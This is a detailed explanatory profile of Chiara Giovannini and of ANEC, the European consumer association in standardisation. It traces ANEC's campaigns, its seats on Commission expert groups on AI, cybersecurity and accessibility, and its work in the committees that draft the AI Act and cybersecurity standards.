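# Chiara Giovannini: career and public work at ANEC, the European consumer voice in standardisation

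## Giovannini's career and what ANEC does

Chiara Giovannini is the Deputy Director-General of ANEC, a Brussels association that represents consumers in the development of European technical standards. She has worked there since 2002. She leads its work on accessibility and on digital products and services, and represents it on committees and advisory groups, many of them run by the European Commission.

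### Standards and who writes them

A standard is a published technical document that sets out how to make, test or manage a product, service or process. Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation, defines it as a technical specification, adopted by a recognised standardisation body for repeated or continuous use, "with which compliance is not compulsory" (European Union, 2024, consolidated text).

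ANEC's *Who we are* explains that mobile phones work abroad because European standards exist for them, while travellers still need plug adaptors because there is no European standard for sockets. Other standards deal with injury. In 2008, a draft international standard for audio equipment would have let portable music players reach 118 to 125 decibels, with a printed warning as the main protection. ANEC objected that many users are children and young adults, who tend not to respond to warnings, and asked for a technical limit. The Commission asked for new standards in June 2009, and the standards bodies approved them in 2011. Players now have a default average limit of 85 decibels. Listeners can override it, up to 100, but then get another warning after every 20 hours of listening.

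Harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests to support a particular EU law, have more legal weight. Much EU product law sets out only what a product must achieve, for example that a toy must be safe, and leaves the technical detail to standards. The Commission sends a formal standardisation request to the European standards bodies, whose committees draft the text. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, a manufacturer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may still use another technical solution, but must then show that it satisfies the law without relying on this presumption.

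For most consumer products, the manufacturer declares conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, and no outside body checks this before sale. ANEC considers the mark no more than a claim by the manufacturer. A gap in a harmonised standard can therefore easily become a flaw in the product, so it matters a good deal who takes part when the committee writes the standard.

The three officially recognised European standards organisations are private associations: CEN for general subjects, CENELEC for electrotechnical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC follow the national delegation principle, under which national standards bodies send the delegations and cast the votes. A consumer organisation can in theory make its case at home and have its country's delegation present it at European level, but ANEC says that consumer expertise in standards is scarce in many countries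 and absent in some, and that business interests dominate the process.

### ANEC's mandate, money and rights

ANEC began in 1995 as a non-profit association under Belgian law, to make up for that weakness with one collective consumer position at European level. The letters come from its old name, the European Association for the Co-ordination of Consumer Representation in Standardisation. It is open to 34 countries: the 27 EU members, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, North Macedonia, Serbia and Turkey. The consumer organisations of each country jointly nominate one person to its General Assembly. Below the assembly, working groups of volunteer experts agree positions by subject, and ANEC's representatives take them into the technical committees.

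ANEC has a narrower remit than BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, with which it shares premises. ANEC follows the writing and use of standards and the laws that rely on them, while BEUC deals with consumer policy in general, from financial services to roaming charges.

Under Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU recognises and funds four organisations to represent interests that have little weight in standardisation, and ANEC represents consumers. According to ANEC's *Annual Review 2021*, the Commission opened a public call for the role in June 2020, selected ANEC again and signed a four-year agreement that ran from January 2021.

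The EU pays about 95 per cent of the cost of ANEC's core mission, and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Norway and Switzerland, pays the rest. The grant for 2020 was 1.44 million euros. Experts give their time without a salary, and the review for 2021 valued that time at 516,000 euros. ANEC lobbies the Commission while depending on its money, which raises a question about its independence. In response, ANEC points to open disputes with the Commission, including one over whether the standard for cigarette lighters should include a test with a panel of children and another over the lack of EU law on the safety of services. These disagreements are real, but they don't settle how far ANEC can oppose its main funder.

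ANEC can sit on technical committees, comment on drafts and deliver formal opinions, but it has no vote in CEN or CENELEC. In 2021 its people attended 568 meetings and submitted 551 sets of comments. It also gave CEN and CENELEC 62 opinions, of which 19 were unfavourable. An unfavourable opinion does not stop a standard if enough national bodies vote for it.

ANEC therefore relies on others to get the changes it wants. For example, it appealed within CEN against EN 81-70, the standard on making lifts accessible, and in June 2021 CEN opened a consultation on changing the clauses on luminance contrast (how much controls differ in brightness from their surroundings). ANEC then asked its members to press for the change in their home countries, because the votes are held at national level.

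ANEC also works through the Commission. In 2025 the main safety standard for household appliances, EN 60335-1, contained a sentence saying that people with disabilities might need extra precautions when using an appliance. ANEC told the Commission that this conflicted with EU law on electrical safety. ANEC (2026) reported in its newsletter that the CENELEC committee deleted the sentence in December 2025 and extended the deletion to the related standards for particular appliances.

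Both stories come from ANEC, which has to reapply for its funding and so has good reason to tell them. The legal scholar Barend van Leeuwen argued in 2017 that ANEC lacks the staff and technical expertise for a major role in European standardisation and gets results on only a limited number of consumer issues. ANEC concedes part of this, acknowledging in one of its brochures that the national delegation principle leaves it without a central role.

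### Education and early jobs

Little information is available about Giovannini's years before ANEC. A three-entry CV published by the European Forum Alpbach, a yearly conference in Austria, puts the letters BA, MA and LLM before Giovannini's name. The speaker biography for the 2026 International Symposium mentions only a master's degree in European law, which may well be the LLM, since an LLM is a master's degree in law. Neither source names a university or a year.

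The first job on Giovannini's CV was at the Association of European Radios, a Brussels trade body for commercial broadcasters, from 1999 to 2000. The entry has no job title.

From 2000 to 2002 Giovannini worked in Lausanne for the Fédération romande des consommateurs, the consumer organisation of French-speaking Switzerland, as *responsable adjointe permanence*, roughly deputy head of the advice service. This is presumably the job behind the 2026 biography's reference to a Swiss consumer organisation. It is the only post on record that is likely to have involved individual consumers and their complaints, and all her work since has been in representation and policy.

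Giovannini joined ANEC in 2002, seven years after it was founded. Her biographies differ on her first post. The one for the 2026 International Symposium gives it as Programme Manager, while her European Forum Alpbach CV lists her as "Research and Innovation Manager" from 2002 onwards. Most likely, the Alpbach CV lists the job she held when she spoke there but gives her arrival at ANEC as its start date, as short CVs often do. If so, she was Programme Manager first and moved to the research post later, but no source gives a date for the move.

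Giovannini was at ANEC before its present head, Stephen Russell. He became Secretary-General in January 2007, after Gottlobe Fabisch resigned the previous September, according to *People in the News* (2007), a notice in the journal *Injury Prevention*.

### The digital-society portfolio

ANEC divides its work by subject, and Giovannini's main subject has been what it calls the digital society. The label covers a lot. ANEC includes under it:

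- websites and devices that people with disabilities can use
- the safety of phones, televisions and music players, and human exposure to electromagnetic fields
- electronic identification, privacy and cybersecurity
- artificial intelligence, including work in JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards for the EU's AI Act
- online disinformation and "smart city" services.

ANEC's long campaign for a common phone charger belongs here as well.

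The volunteer experts in the working group set priorities and agree on these positions, so a manager in the secretariat doesn't decide them alone. ANEC says the secretariat coordinates the groups and keeps in contact with the EU institutions and the standards bodies. Because the work is shared, it is hard to credit any one person with a result. Two older campaigns illustrate what the work involved.

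The first concerned radio-frequency identification, or RFID. An RFID tag is a small chip with an antenna, and a reader can identify it by radio without touching it. Shops and manufacturers wanted tags on goods to track stock. But a tag can keep responding to readers after a consumer buys the product, so someone with a reader could track the object and therefore its owner.

ANEC wanted RFID tags switched off by default at the checkout, rather than only when a customer knew about the tag and asked for its deactivation. On 12 May 2009 the Commission adopted a recommendation that took this "opt-in" approach and called for a single sign to tell shoppers that a tag was present. The Commission also ordered standards on data protection, privacy and information security for RFID. ANEC attributes the order's references to "privacy by design" to its own study of RFID standards. In June 2010 the European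 Parliament backed disabling tags automatically at the point of sale unless the consumer expressly agreed otherwise. The European standards, one for a logo and others for procedures to protect personal data, followed in 2014.

That result came five years after the recommendation. ANEC had got its principle into official texts, but neither a Commission recommendation nor a standard is binding, so retailers remained free to disregard the principle within the limits of general data protection law.

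ANEC campaigned for accessible public websites with the European Blind Union, the European Disability Forum and AGE Platform Europe, which represents older people. They called on the Commission to propose legislation that would make the web accessible to all by 2015. The Commission published a proposal in December 2012, and the Parliament and the member states argued over it for almost four years before the Web Accessibility Directive passed on 26 October 2016. By ANEC's account, the Parliament had improved the proposal by extending it to more websites and to mobile apps, and by strengthening enforcement.

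The directive requires public bodies to make their sites accessible, and a harmonised standard, EN 301 549 on accessible digital products and services, supplies the technical detail. The Commission asked for a version to support the directive, and the standards bodies published it in August 2018. A public body whose website follows the standard can rely on the presumption of conformity.

The coalition did not get everything it wanted. The law came after its target date and covered only the public sector, so shops and banks did not have to change. The EU covered part of the private sector separately, in the European Accessibility Act of 2019.

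Giovannini's role in the two campaigns is unknown. She worked at ANEC throughout both, and her post in research and innovation would fit the RFID study in particular. But ANEC credits both campaigns to the association and its partners and names no staff, so they show only what the portfolio contained. She also worked on subjects that were not digital. *Consumer expectations on market surveillance*, a presentation of hers that ANEC lists without a date, addressed the checks that authorities make on goods already on sale. She gave it at a workshop of EMARS, a project of European product-safety authorities.

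### Deputy head of ANEC

Giovannini was Deputy Secretary-General by November 2018. ANEC gives her that title in its record of her appointment that month to the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The date of her promotion is not on record. The Alpbach CV doesn't give her the deputy title, which suggests that it predates the promotion, but the CV is undated.

By October 2022 Giovannini's title had become Deputy Director-General. On 15 June 2022 an extraordinary general meeting of ANEC had adopted new statutes, which changed the association's legal name to "The European consumer voice in standardisation" and the title of its head from Secretary-General to Director-General. The deputy's title evidently changed to match, although no source confirms this, and nothing suggests that she moved to a different job.

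Russell was still Director-General in early 2026, so Giovannini has had the same superior for as long as she has been deputy. The secretariat is small, with eleven people listed in January 2026, including administrative and accounting staff. ANEC listed Giovannini twice, as Deputy Director-General and as Senior Manager for Accessibility and Digital Society, with innovation in brackets. The biography for the 2026 International Symposium gives her second title as "Senior Manager, Policy & Innovation", but the duties it describes match the staff list: she deputises for the Director-General, leads on accessibility and digital society, and is responsible for "horizontal and strategic policy issues".

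ANEC's accessibility work also extends beyond websites. In 2008 it joined the work on EN 17210, the standard for accessible buildings and public spaces, and it led the drafting. The standard came out in 2021. ANEC's more recent work supports the European Accessibility Act. It contributed to the revision of EN 17161, which sets out how to build accessibility into an organisation's design, purchasing and testing from the start. It also welcomed a technical report, adopted on 1 January 2026, on how public authorities can require accessibility when they buy digital products and check suppliers' claims. ANEC still sees a large gap in the law because no binding EU rules cover the accessibility of buildings.

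In Brussels, "horizontal" policy is policy that cuts across products and sectors. The largest such subject in 2026 was the revision of Regulation 1025/2012, the source of ANEC's status and funding. At the start of the year, the Commission planned to adopt a proposal in the third quarter. ANEC asked for limited amendments to the existing system, with the Commission keeping final responsibility for checking that harmonised standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights. It wanted everyone who might need a harmonised standard to be able to at least read it. It also asked the EU to keep supporting the Annex III organisations, arguing that consumer representation at national level remains limited in many countries. ANEC was created in 1995 for much the same reason.

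## Seats on European Commission expert groups

The European Commission sets up expert groups to get outside advice. A group can comment on plans, write reports and recommend new laws, but it can't decide anything. The Commission's 2018 *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, for a new group on artificial intelligence, specified that the Commission would not have to act on the group's reports. The group would act at the Commission's request, with Commission staff as its secretariat. Members would get their travel expenses but no pay. They were to agree by consensus or, failing that, by simple majority, and anyone who voted against a report or abstained could have their reasons annexed to it.

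Some members of Commission expert groups sit in a personal capacity and must act independently. Others represent an interest that several organisations share. An organisation can also be a member itself and nominate a representative, though the Commission can refuse the nominee and ask for someone else. Giovannini almost certainly sits on these groups as ANEC's representative. ANEC announced that Giovannini "was appointed" to the AI group, but it also describes itself as the member and signed the group's reports.

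### How ANEC joined the AI group

The main tasks of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) were to write ethics guidelines for AI and to recommend policy and investment measures to the EU and its governments. The Commission had planned for up to 30 members but named 52 in June 2018, from about 500 applications.

ANEC was not one of them. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list all 52 members, 44 present on 27 June and eight absent with apologies. Giovannini is not among them, but Ursula Pachl of BEUC is, so consumers had a representative from the start.

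By December the membership had changed. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists Giovannini, for ANEC, and a new member from Airbus. The members from AlgorithmWatch, BMW and Sigfox, a French technology company, no longer appear. The list has 51 names, although the draft still refers to "the 52 of us".

The European Commission (2022) later explained that it had replaced departing members from a reserve list, choosing people with similar profiles where it could. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation, left in October 2018. ANEC's newsletter *International Product Safety Week 2018 (IPSW2018)* (2018) announced Giovannini's appointment the following month. ANEC most likely took AlgorithmWatch's place, because the other two departing members came from companies, for which Airbus was a closer match. ANEC had probably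 applied in the spring and been put on the reserve list. This is an inference, because the Commission did not say who replaced whom.

Giovannini joined the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence partway through its work. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, lists nine meetings before the group adopted its guidelines, and at least three took place before ANEC joined. The group's rules of procedure made its deliberations confidential, so what Giovannini argued there is unknown. Only her public statements and ANEC's account of its own position are available.

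### The ethics guidelines

The group published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises their seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and keep a check on the system
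- technical robustness and safety, including accuracy, security and a fallback plan
- privacy and data governance
- transparency, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and explaining its decisions to them
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for people with disabilities
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, with audits and a way for people to get redress.

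The requirements came with a list of questions that developers could use to check their own systems. Organisations tested the list in the second half of 2019, and the group issued a final version in July 2020.

The December draft had ten requirements. One was "design for all", under which developers were to ask whether people with special needs or disabilities could use the system. In the final text this became part of the requirement on diversity and fairness. Accessibility is Giovannini's field, but it is unclear whether she influenced this requirement. She had only just joined the group when the draft came out, and Klaus Höckner, from an Austrian association for blind and visually impaired people, had been a member since June.

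Many of the comments were about the guidelines being voluntary. According to Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, some commenters thought the draft mixed up ethics and law in a way that suggested "ethics-washing", meaning the use of ethical principles to avoid binding rules. The group had a small legal task force separate the legal duties in the text from the ethical ones. Smuha thinks it is misplaced to criticise the group for writing non-binding guidelines, because the Commission had asked for them and no expert group can make binding rules. This defence is fair to the group, but it leaves open whether the Commission should have started with ethics.

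On the day the guidelines came out, ANEC, BEUC and the digital rights organisation Access Now, all members of the group, issued a joint statement, which BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019) reproduces. They supported the guidelines but insisted that these could only be a first step, and they wanted binding rules to follow. Pachl said that "ethics are not enforceable protections."

In the statement, Giovannini argued that consumers will trust AI systems only if they are sure of their rights, and that because these systems are dynamic, "we need to update our static legislation, standards and enforcement procedures". She didn't explain "static", but presumably she meant that product rules mostly deal with a product as it was when it went on sale, while an AI system can change after someone buys it. She was the only one of the three people quoted to mention standards.

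The organisations asked the Commission to map the laws that already applied to AI, find the gaps, and update the laws where needed, especially on safety, liability, consumer protection and data protection. They also asked for a review of enforcement and for new consumer rights to make algorithms transparent, fair and accountable.

One sentence on ANEC's website contradicts all this. In it, ANEC writes that it signed the guidelines "as ANEC is an opponent of most of the content". The word "opponent" is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps for "proponent", since opposition would be an odd reason to sign and a few lines later the same page refers to the joint statement "in support of these guidelines". Smuha also records that every member signed and none used the right to write a dissenting opinion. However, members who signed did not necessarily agree with every sentence, since the group adopted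 the document as a whole.

### The policy recommendations

In its second report, published on 26 June 2019, the group recommended what the EU and its governments should do, and this time it discussed binding rules. It asked policymakers to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. It also called on them to explore regulation for the "critical concerns" in the guidelines, which included covert AI systems and the tracking of individuals.

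ANEC signed this report too, on the grounds that it took most of ANEC's comments into account. ANEC highlights its recommendations on the role of standards and on mapping existing regulation and considering new rules. The mapping had been the first demand in the April statement. This is the best evidence that ANEC's membership made a difference, but it is ANEC's own account, and other members may well have wanted the same. ANEC was also the group's link to the European standards bodies, which were then planning their own work on AI.

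Binding rules followed the guidelines, which some critics had feared would replace regulation. The Commission set out its options in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, in April 2021. ANEC had asked in September 2020 for mandatory requirements on all AI applications, but the act is narrower and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems.

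### Industry's share of the seats

The AI HLEG ended with 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Critics objected that industry had too many seats, and the Commission had to answer a question from the European Parliament about how it had chosen the members.

Commissioner Thierry Breton, replying for the European Commission in January 2022, argued that the two reports covered far more than ethics and needed people who knew about research, business, law and the use of AI in practice. The Commission also wanted companies of different types and sizes from different sectors, which meant including many of them. That explains the number of companies, but not why civil society had only six seats, two of which presumably belonged to ANEC and BEUC.

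Smuha has a better defence, although she coordinated the group and was hardly a neutral observer. The group worked by consensus, so no camp could impose its views on the others. The most heated dispute, which went on until the last hour of the last meeting, was over whether to list artificial general intelligence (AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can) as a long-term risk. She reports that members often did not split into industry, academia and civil society on such questions. Even if the group had voted, industry would have been three short of a majority in the final line-up.

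But consensus gives everyone a veto, including companies that prefer weaker wording. A consumer organisation could refuse to sign a text it thought too weak, but it couldn't make the group adopt a stronger one. This may be why ANEC, BEUC and Access Now signed the guidelines and made their demands separately.

### The AI Act Advisory Forum

Giovannini also represents ANEC on the AI Act Advisory Forum. Article 67 of the Act established the forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, on applying and enforcing the law. Its subjects include problems with standards, where ANEC has most to offer.

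Applications to join the Forum closed in September 2025, and seven months later the Commission had announced neither the members nor a first meeting. In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to the head of the Commission's AI Office to protest the delay. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* gives the full text. The signatories pointed out that the Forum was the only formal channel in the AI Act for advice from all kinds of stakeholders, and that important work on applying the law was already under way or finished. Without the Forum, they argued, influence depended on contacts and closeness to Brussels, which many civil society groups lack.

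BEUC and the European Disability Forum signed the letter, but ANEC did not. ANEC has an office in Brussels and long-standing contacts with the Commission, so the delay probably harmed it less than it harmed most of the signatories. There is no public explanation of why ANEC did not sign.

The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It also announced a separate panel of 60 scientists and other experts to advise on general-purpose AI. The Commission says it chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. They serve for two years and can be reappointed once.

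Five bodies have permanent seats, including CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, so the organisations that write the standards have a more secure place than ANEC, which tries to influence them. ANEC does have a vote here, unlike in CEN and CENELEC, but only on the co-chairs and the rules of procedure.

The first meeting took place online on 19 June 2026, according to FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency and another permanent member. Members discussed guidelines on transparency duties and on which AI systems count as high-risk, according to DCN's *Nicola Palladino appointed as a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum*, an academic network's notice about one of its own researchers. Enforcement by the Commission's AI Office and national authorities was due to start six weeks later, on 2 August, which lends some weight to the complaint about delay. Nothing published so far shows what Giovannini has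 contributed. The forum has 174 members, so each can get little time in plenary meetings, and any influence is more likely to come through the smaller subgroups and written opinions.

### Cybersecurity, consumer policy and accessibility

Giovannini also sits on the expert group for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software, including connected toys and baby monitors. ANEC applied for a place in October 2024, and the Commission selected it in November. ANEC attended the first meeting and later ones in 2025. Before the law passed, ANEC wanted outside bodies to assess more connected consumer products, many of which the proposal did not class as high-risk. ANEC welcomed the final text but said the text did not fully reflect its positions.

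Giovannini also sits on the Consumer Policy Advisory Group, which covers consumer policy in general rather than a single law, and on the expert group for the European Accessibility Act, which covers products such as computers, smartphones and cash machines. When the EU institutions reached a provisional deal on the act in November 2018, ANEC welcomed it but regretted that it left out transport and buildings. The expert group can advise on how to apply the act, but only the Parliament and the member states can widen its scope.

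Giovannini does not fill all of ANEC's places on Commission groups. For the group on the Web Accessibility Directive, ANEC and its three partners from the campaign for that law jointly nominated one expert. ANEC also belonged to a group on AI and connected products in consumer safety, which finished its work in early 2021. ANEC reports that the group's final opinion included several proposals from ANEC and BEUC. It does not name its representative in either case.

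Giovannini is a "sherpa" on the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which advises the Commission on priorities for standards. The term comes from summit diplomacy, where it means an official who prepares meetings for a leader. On a forum like this, the members are heads of organisations who meet only occasionally, so their sherpas go through the papers, negotiate over drafts and try to settle disagreements beforehand. Presumably ANEC's member is Russell, its Director-General, and Giovannini does much of the detailed preparation.

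## ANEC's work in the committees that write AI and cybersecurity standards

Giovannini leads ANEC's work on digital products, but other people often sit in the committees. ANEC's working group on the digital society briefs the experts who represent it in JTC 21, the AI standards committee. One of those experts, Pete Eisenegger, addressed JTC 21's plenary meeting at the University of Bath in June 2024. Cezara Popovici, also of ANEC, became co-chair of JTC 21's group on inclusiveness in 2025. In a long account of its digital work, ANEC mentions Giovannini only for her appointment to the AI HLEG. She presumably coordinated the experts and agreed with them what to ask for.

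### The path of a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard goes through six stages. ANEC can make its case at every stage but cannot vote at any of them. The European Commission described most of the stages in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission drafts a standardisation request. It consults the Annex III organisations directly, and a committee of member states gives an opinion. ANEC can ask for subjects to go in or stay out.
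2. Experts in a working group write the draft. A representative of ANEC can join any working group, read its documents and propose wording.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry. National standards bodies gather comments from anyone interested, then vote and send in comments of their own. ANEC comments directly, and its members can lobby the bodies in their home countries.
4. The working group revises the draft and the national bodies hold a formal vote. ANEC can only give an opinion.
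5. The Commission assesses whether the standard does what the law and the request demand. It can hire outside assessors for this, known as HAS consultants. ANEC can send the Commission its objections.
6. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, with or without restrictions, or declines to cite it. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard. ANEC can't, so it would have to persuade one of them to do so.

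ANEC's right to give an opinion may have little effect. At a CEN-CENELEC seminar in January 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the Annex III organisation for workers, called the right "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and said it hardly uses the right (ETUC, 2026). ETUC would rather influence the national bodies' votes, but it doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 countries. ANEC has the same problem, though it uses the right far more often than ETUC.

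### EN 18031 and the security of connected products

In December 2016 and November 2017, ANEC warned the Commission about insecure smart toys and children's smart watches. It wanted mandatory security rules under the Radio Equipment Directive, the EU law on products that use radio signals. The Commission drafted such rules, partly to protect personal data and prevent fraud, and a request for standards to support them. ANEC commented on the request and supported it, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it in September 2022.

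The result was EN 18031, a three-part standard. The first part covers internet-connected radio equipment in general. The second covers equipment that processes data, including toys, childcare products and wearables, and the third covers equipment that handles virtual money or other monetary value.

The public enquiry ran from August to 16 November 2023. Because the drafts affected so many consumer products, ANEC consulted the experts in all its working groups as well as its General Assembly. The drafts included some of its earlier comments, but ANEC still found the requirements too general and the test methods unclear, and it decided not to support the drafts. The national bodies did not accept them either, though ANEC can have persuaded at most some of those bodies.

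The working group then went through the comments. ANEC objected to the "unless" conditions, which added exceptions to the requirements and, in its view, gave manufacturers too much freedom. It also complained that the tests did not cover manufacturers' justifications, and it wanted detailed, specific documentation.

ANEC again withheld its support in the formal vote, which closed on 27 June 2024, but this time the national bodies approved all three parts. The HAS consultant then assessed the standards negatively, partly because they lacked a risk assessment. On 28 January 2025 the Commission cited them anyway, with restrictions, and published guidance on which parts give no presumption of conformity. The legal requirements took effect on 1 August 2025.

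ANEC says that the consultant echoed its concerns and that the restrictions reflect many of them, though not all. The consultant may well have found the same faults independently, but the episode suggests that ANEC's arguments can have more influence on the assessment than on the vote. An assessor has to judge whether a standard satisfies the law, while national bodies can approve it for other reasons, such as industry needing a standard by a deadline.

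ANEC is now working on standards for the Cyber Resilience Act. In 2023 it opposed a CEN-CENELEC position paper on the proposed law, saying the paper gave only industry's view, but most of the national members approved it. In 2024 ANEC joined the group that drafts the standards. ANEC says the Commission's standardisation request of January 2025 reflected its comments.

### From the focus group to JTC 21

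CEN and CENELEC set up a focus group in December 2018 to plan European standards for AI. ANEC describes itself as the "liaison person" between that group and the AI HLEG. That person was very probably Giovannini, but there is no record of what she did as a liaison.

The focus group recommended a permanent committee, and ANEC supported the plan in August 2020. ANEC asked that the new committee write standards for European needs and values instead of only adopting those of ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. ANEC joined the committee, JTC 21, in April 2021 and now takes part in all of its working groups. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission called ANEC "very active" there, but said that ECOS, the Annex III organisation for the environment, seemed to be monitoring the work without joining the technical discussions.

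Private foundations pay for part of this work. The European AI Fund supported ANEC's work in JTC 21. From 2022 to June 2024, ANEC and BEUC shared a grant from the Mercator Foundation, which let ANEC join the working groups on operational and engineering aspects. ANEC stayed in both groups after the grant ended. The EU pays for nearly all of ANEC's core mission, but that funding was evidently not enough for ANEC to follow AI standards closely.

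The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act. ANEC had objected a year earlier that the definitions might change, and that finished standards could pressure lawmakers to leave the proposal unchanged. The Commission had to replace the request in 2025, as it had expected. ANEC also wanted to keep bias in data out of the request, presumably because it doubts that technical standards can settle questions of fundamental rights. The 2025 request still covers Article 10 of the Act, which deals with data and bias.

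In August 2023 ANEC submitted negative comments on JTC 21's draft work programme. The committee planned to use some ISO and IEC standards, but ANEC couldn't see how it had concluded that they met the request. ANEC asked for the reasoning and for measures to ensure that the standards would comply with EU law on fundamental rights and data protection. The programme that went to the Commission in September 2023 reflected these comments only in part. ANEC's 2025 factsheet *How can standards help consumers trust AI?* explains that ANEC distrusts international standardisation because consumers have little say there, while global companies and undemocratic countries have a lot.

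The Commission later gave some support to ANEC's doubts. It ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, was unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement on quality management, because "risk" had different meanings in the standard and the Act, and their management systems had different aims.

ANEC had more success with a December 2023 proposal to start work on a European standard for AI risk management. ANEC got references added to "vulnerable people", "long-term risks", the use of water and energy, and managing risk over a system's whole lifecycle. It then asked its members and partners to lobby for the proposal at national level, and the proposal passed. This is the clearest case of ANEC changing a JTC 21 text. But a proposal only sets out what a standard should cover, and the drafters can still give a phrase like "long-term risks" very little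 weight in the standard itself.

Eisenegger's speech in June 2024 was about what happens after a product goes on sale. The AI Act regulates products on the market, yet few contributors to JTC 21 had direct experience of maintaining one, including updating it and supporting its users. ANEC asked the committee to find more people with that experience. It also complained that the working groups met so often that civil society organisations would struggle to keep up.

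In June 2025 ANEC published comments on the drafts for risk management and quality management. It wanted risk assessments based on people's rights and stronger wording on transparency and human oversight.

### Late standards and a later deadline

The revised request moved the deadline for the AI standards from April to August 2025. ANEC supported the revised request but warned that the standards would not be ready until 2026. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together.

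In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to develop standards faster. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) describes an exceptional measure under which a draft that passes the public enquiry can skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. This is a loss for ANEC, because companies could be using the first version for years before ANEC's comments have any effect.

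The first AI Act standard to come out was EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how an AI provider organises its work, so following it does not show that any particular system is safe. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, lists a formal approval vote closing on 11 June, which suggests that the standard did not skip that vote after all. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's decision to cite it made it applicable on 14 October 2026.

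ANEC and its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). This is good evidence that they took part, but it doesn't establish that any particular clause came from them.

Other standards are further behind. JTC 21's draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives January 2027 as the planned publication date.

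The EU has postponed the main obligations for high-risk AI systems to allow for the delay. They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. This gives the committees more time, but consumers will wait longer for the protection.

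ANEC wants the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards don't arrive or are too weak. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It also intended to assess the AI standards itself, without HAS consultants, because it has its own AI experts. The Commission probably knows the AI Act better than an outside consultant would, but unlike a consultant, it badly needs the standards to be ready.

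### Who takes part

ANEC says that industry sends "the vast majority" of the experts who draft AI standards, but it gives no figures. The Commission cites contrary results from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent to the committee's experts in March 2025. In those results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half.

The two claims are hard to reconcile, and the survey doesn't show which is right. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave no separate figure for civil society. An "independent" expert could also be a consultant with clients in the industry. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the standards. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while a consumer organisation may have one person for several working groups.

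The inclusiveness group dates from January 2023, when ETUC and Small Business Standards, the Annex III organisation for small firms, proposed it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) announced Popovici's appointment as co-chair alongside Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC, who was already leading the group. Commission officials and a few industry representatives take part in its monthly meetings. ANEC has drafted practical proposals for the group on how to include civil society, with indicators to measure progress. ANEC has not reported whether JTC 21 adopted them.

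ANEC has also tried to get more consumer experts into the national bodies. With money from the European AI & Society Fund, it set up a task force of nine consumer experts from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They met in Brussels on 28 and 29 April 2025 for training and talks with staff from the Commission's AI Office and from CEN and CENELEC. An expert who joins a national committee on AI can help decide how that country votes. But the task force covered only eight of the 34 countries, and the grant funded one year's work.

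In October 2025 ANEC held a training session for civil society on fundamental rights in the AI standards, as part of a project that included a checklist for organisations commenting on drafts. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened later that month.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't see who writes the standards or read the minutes. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, and to make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

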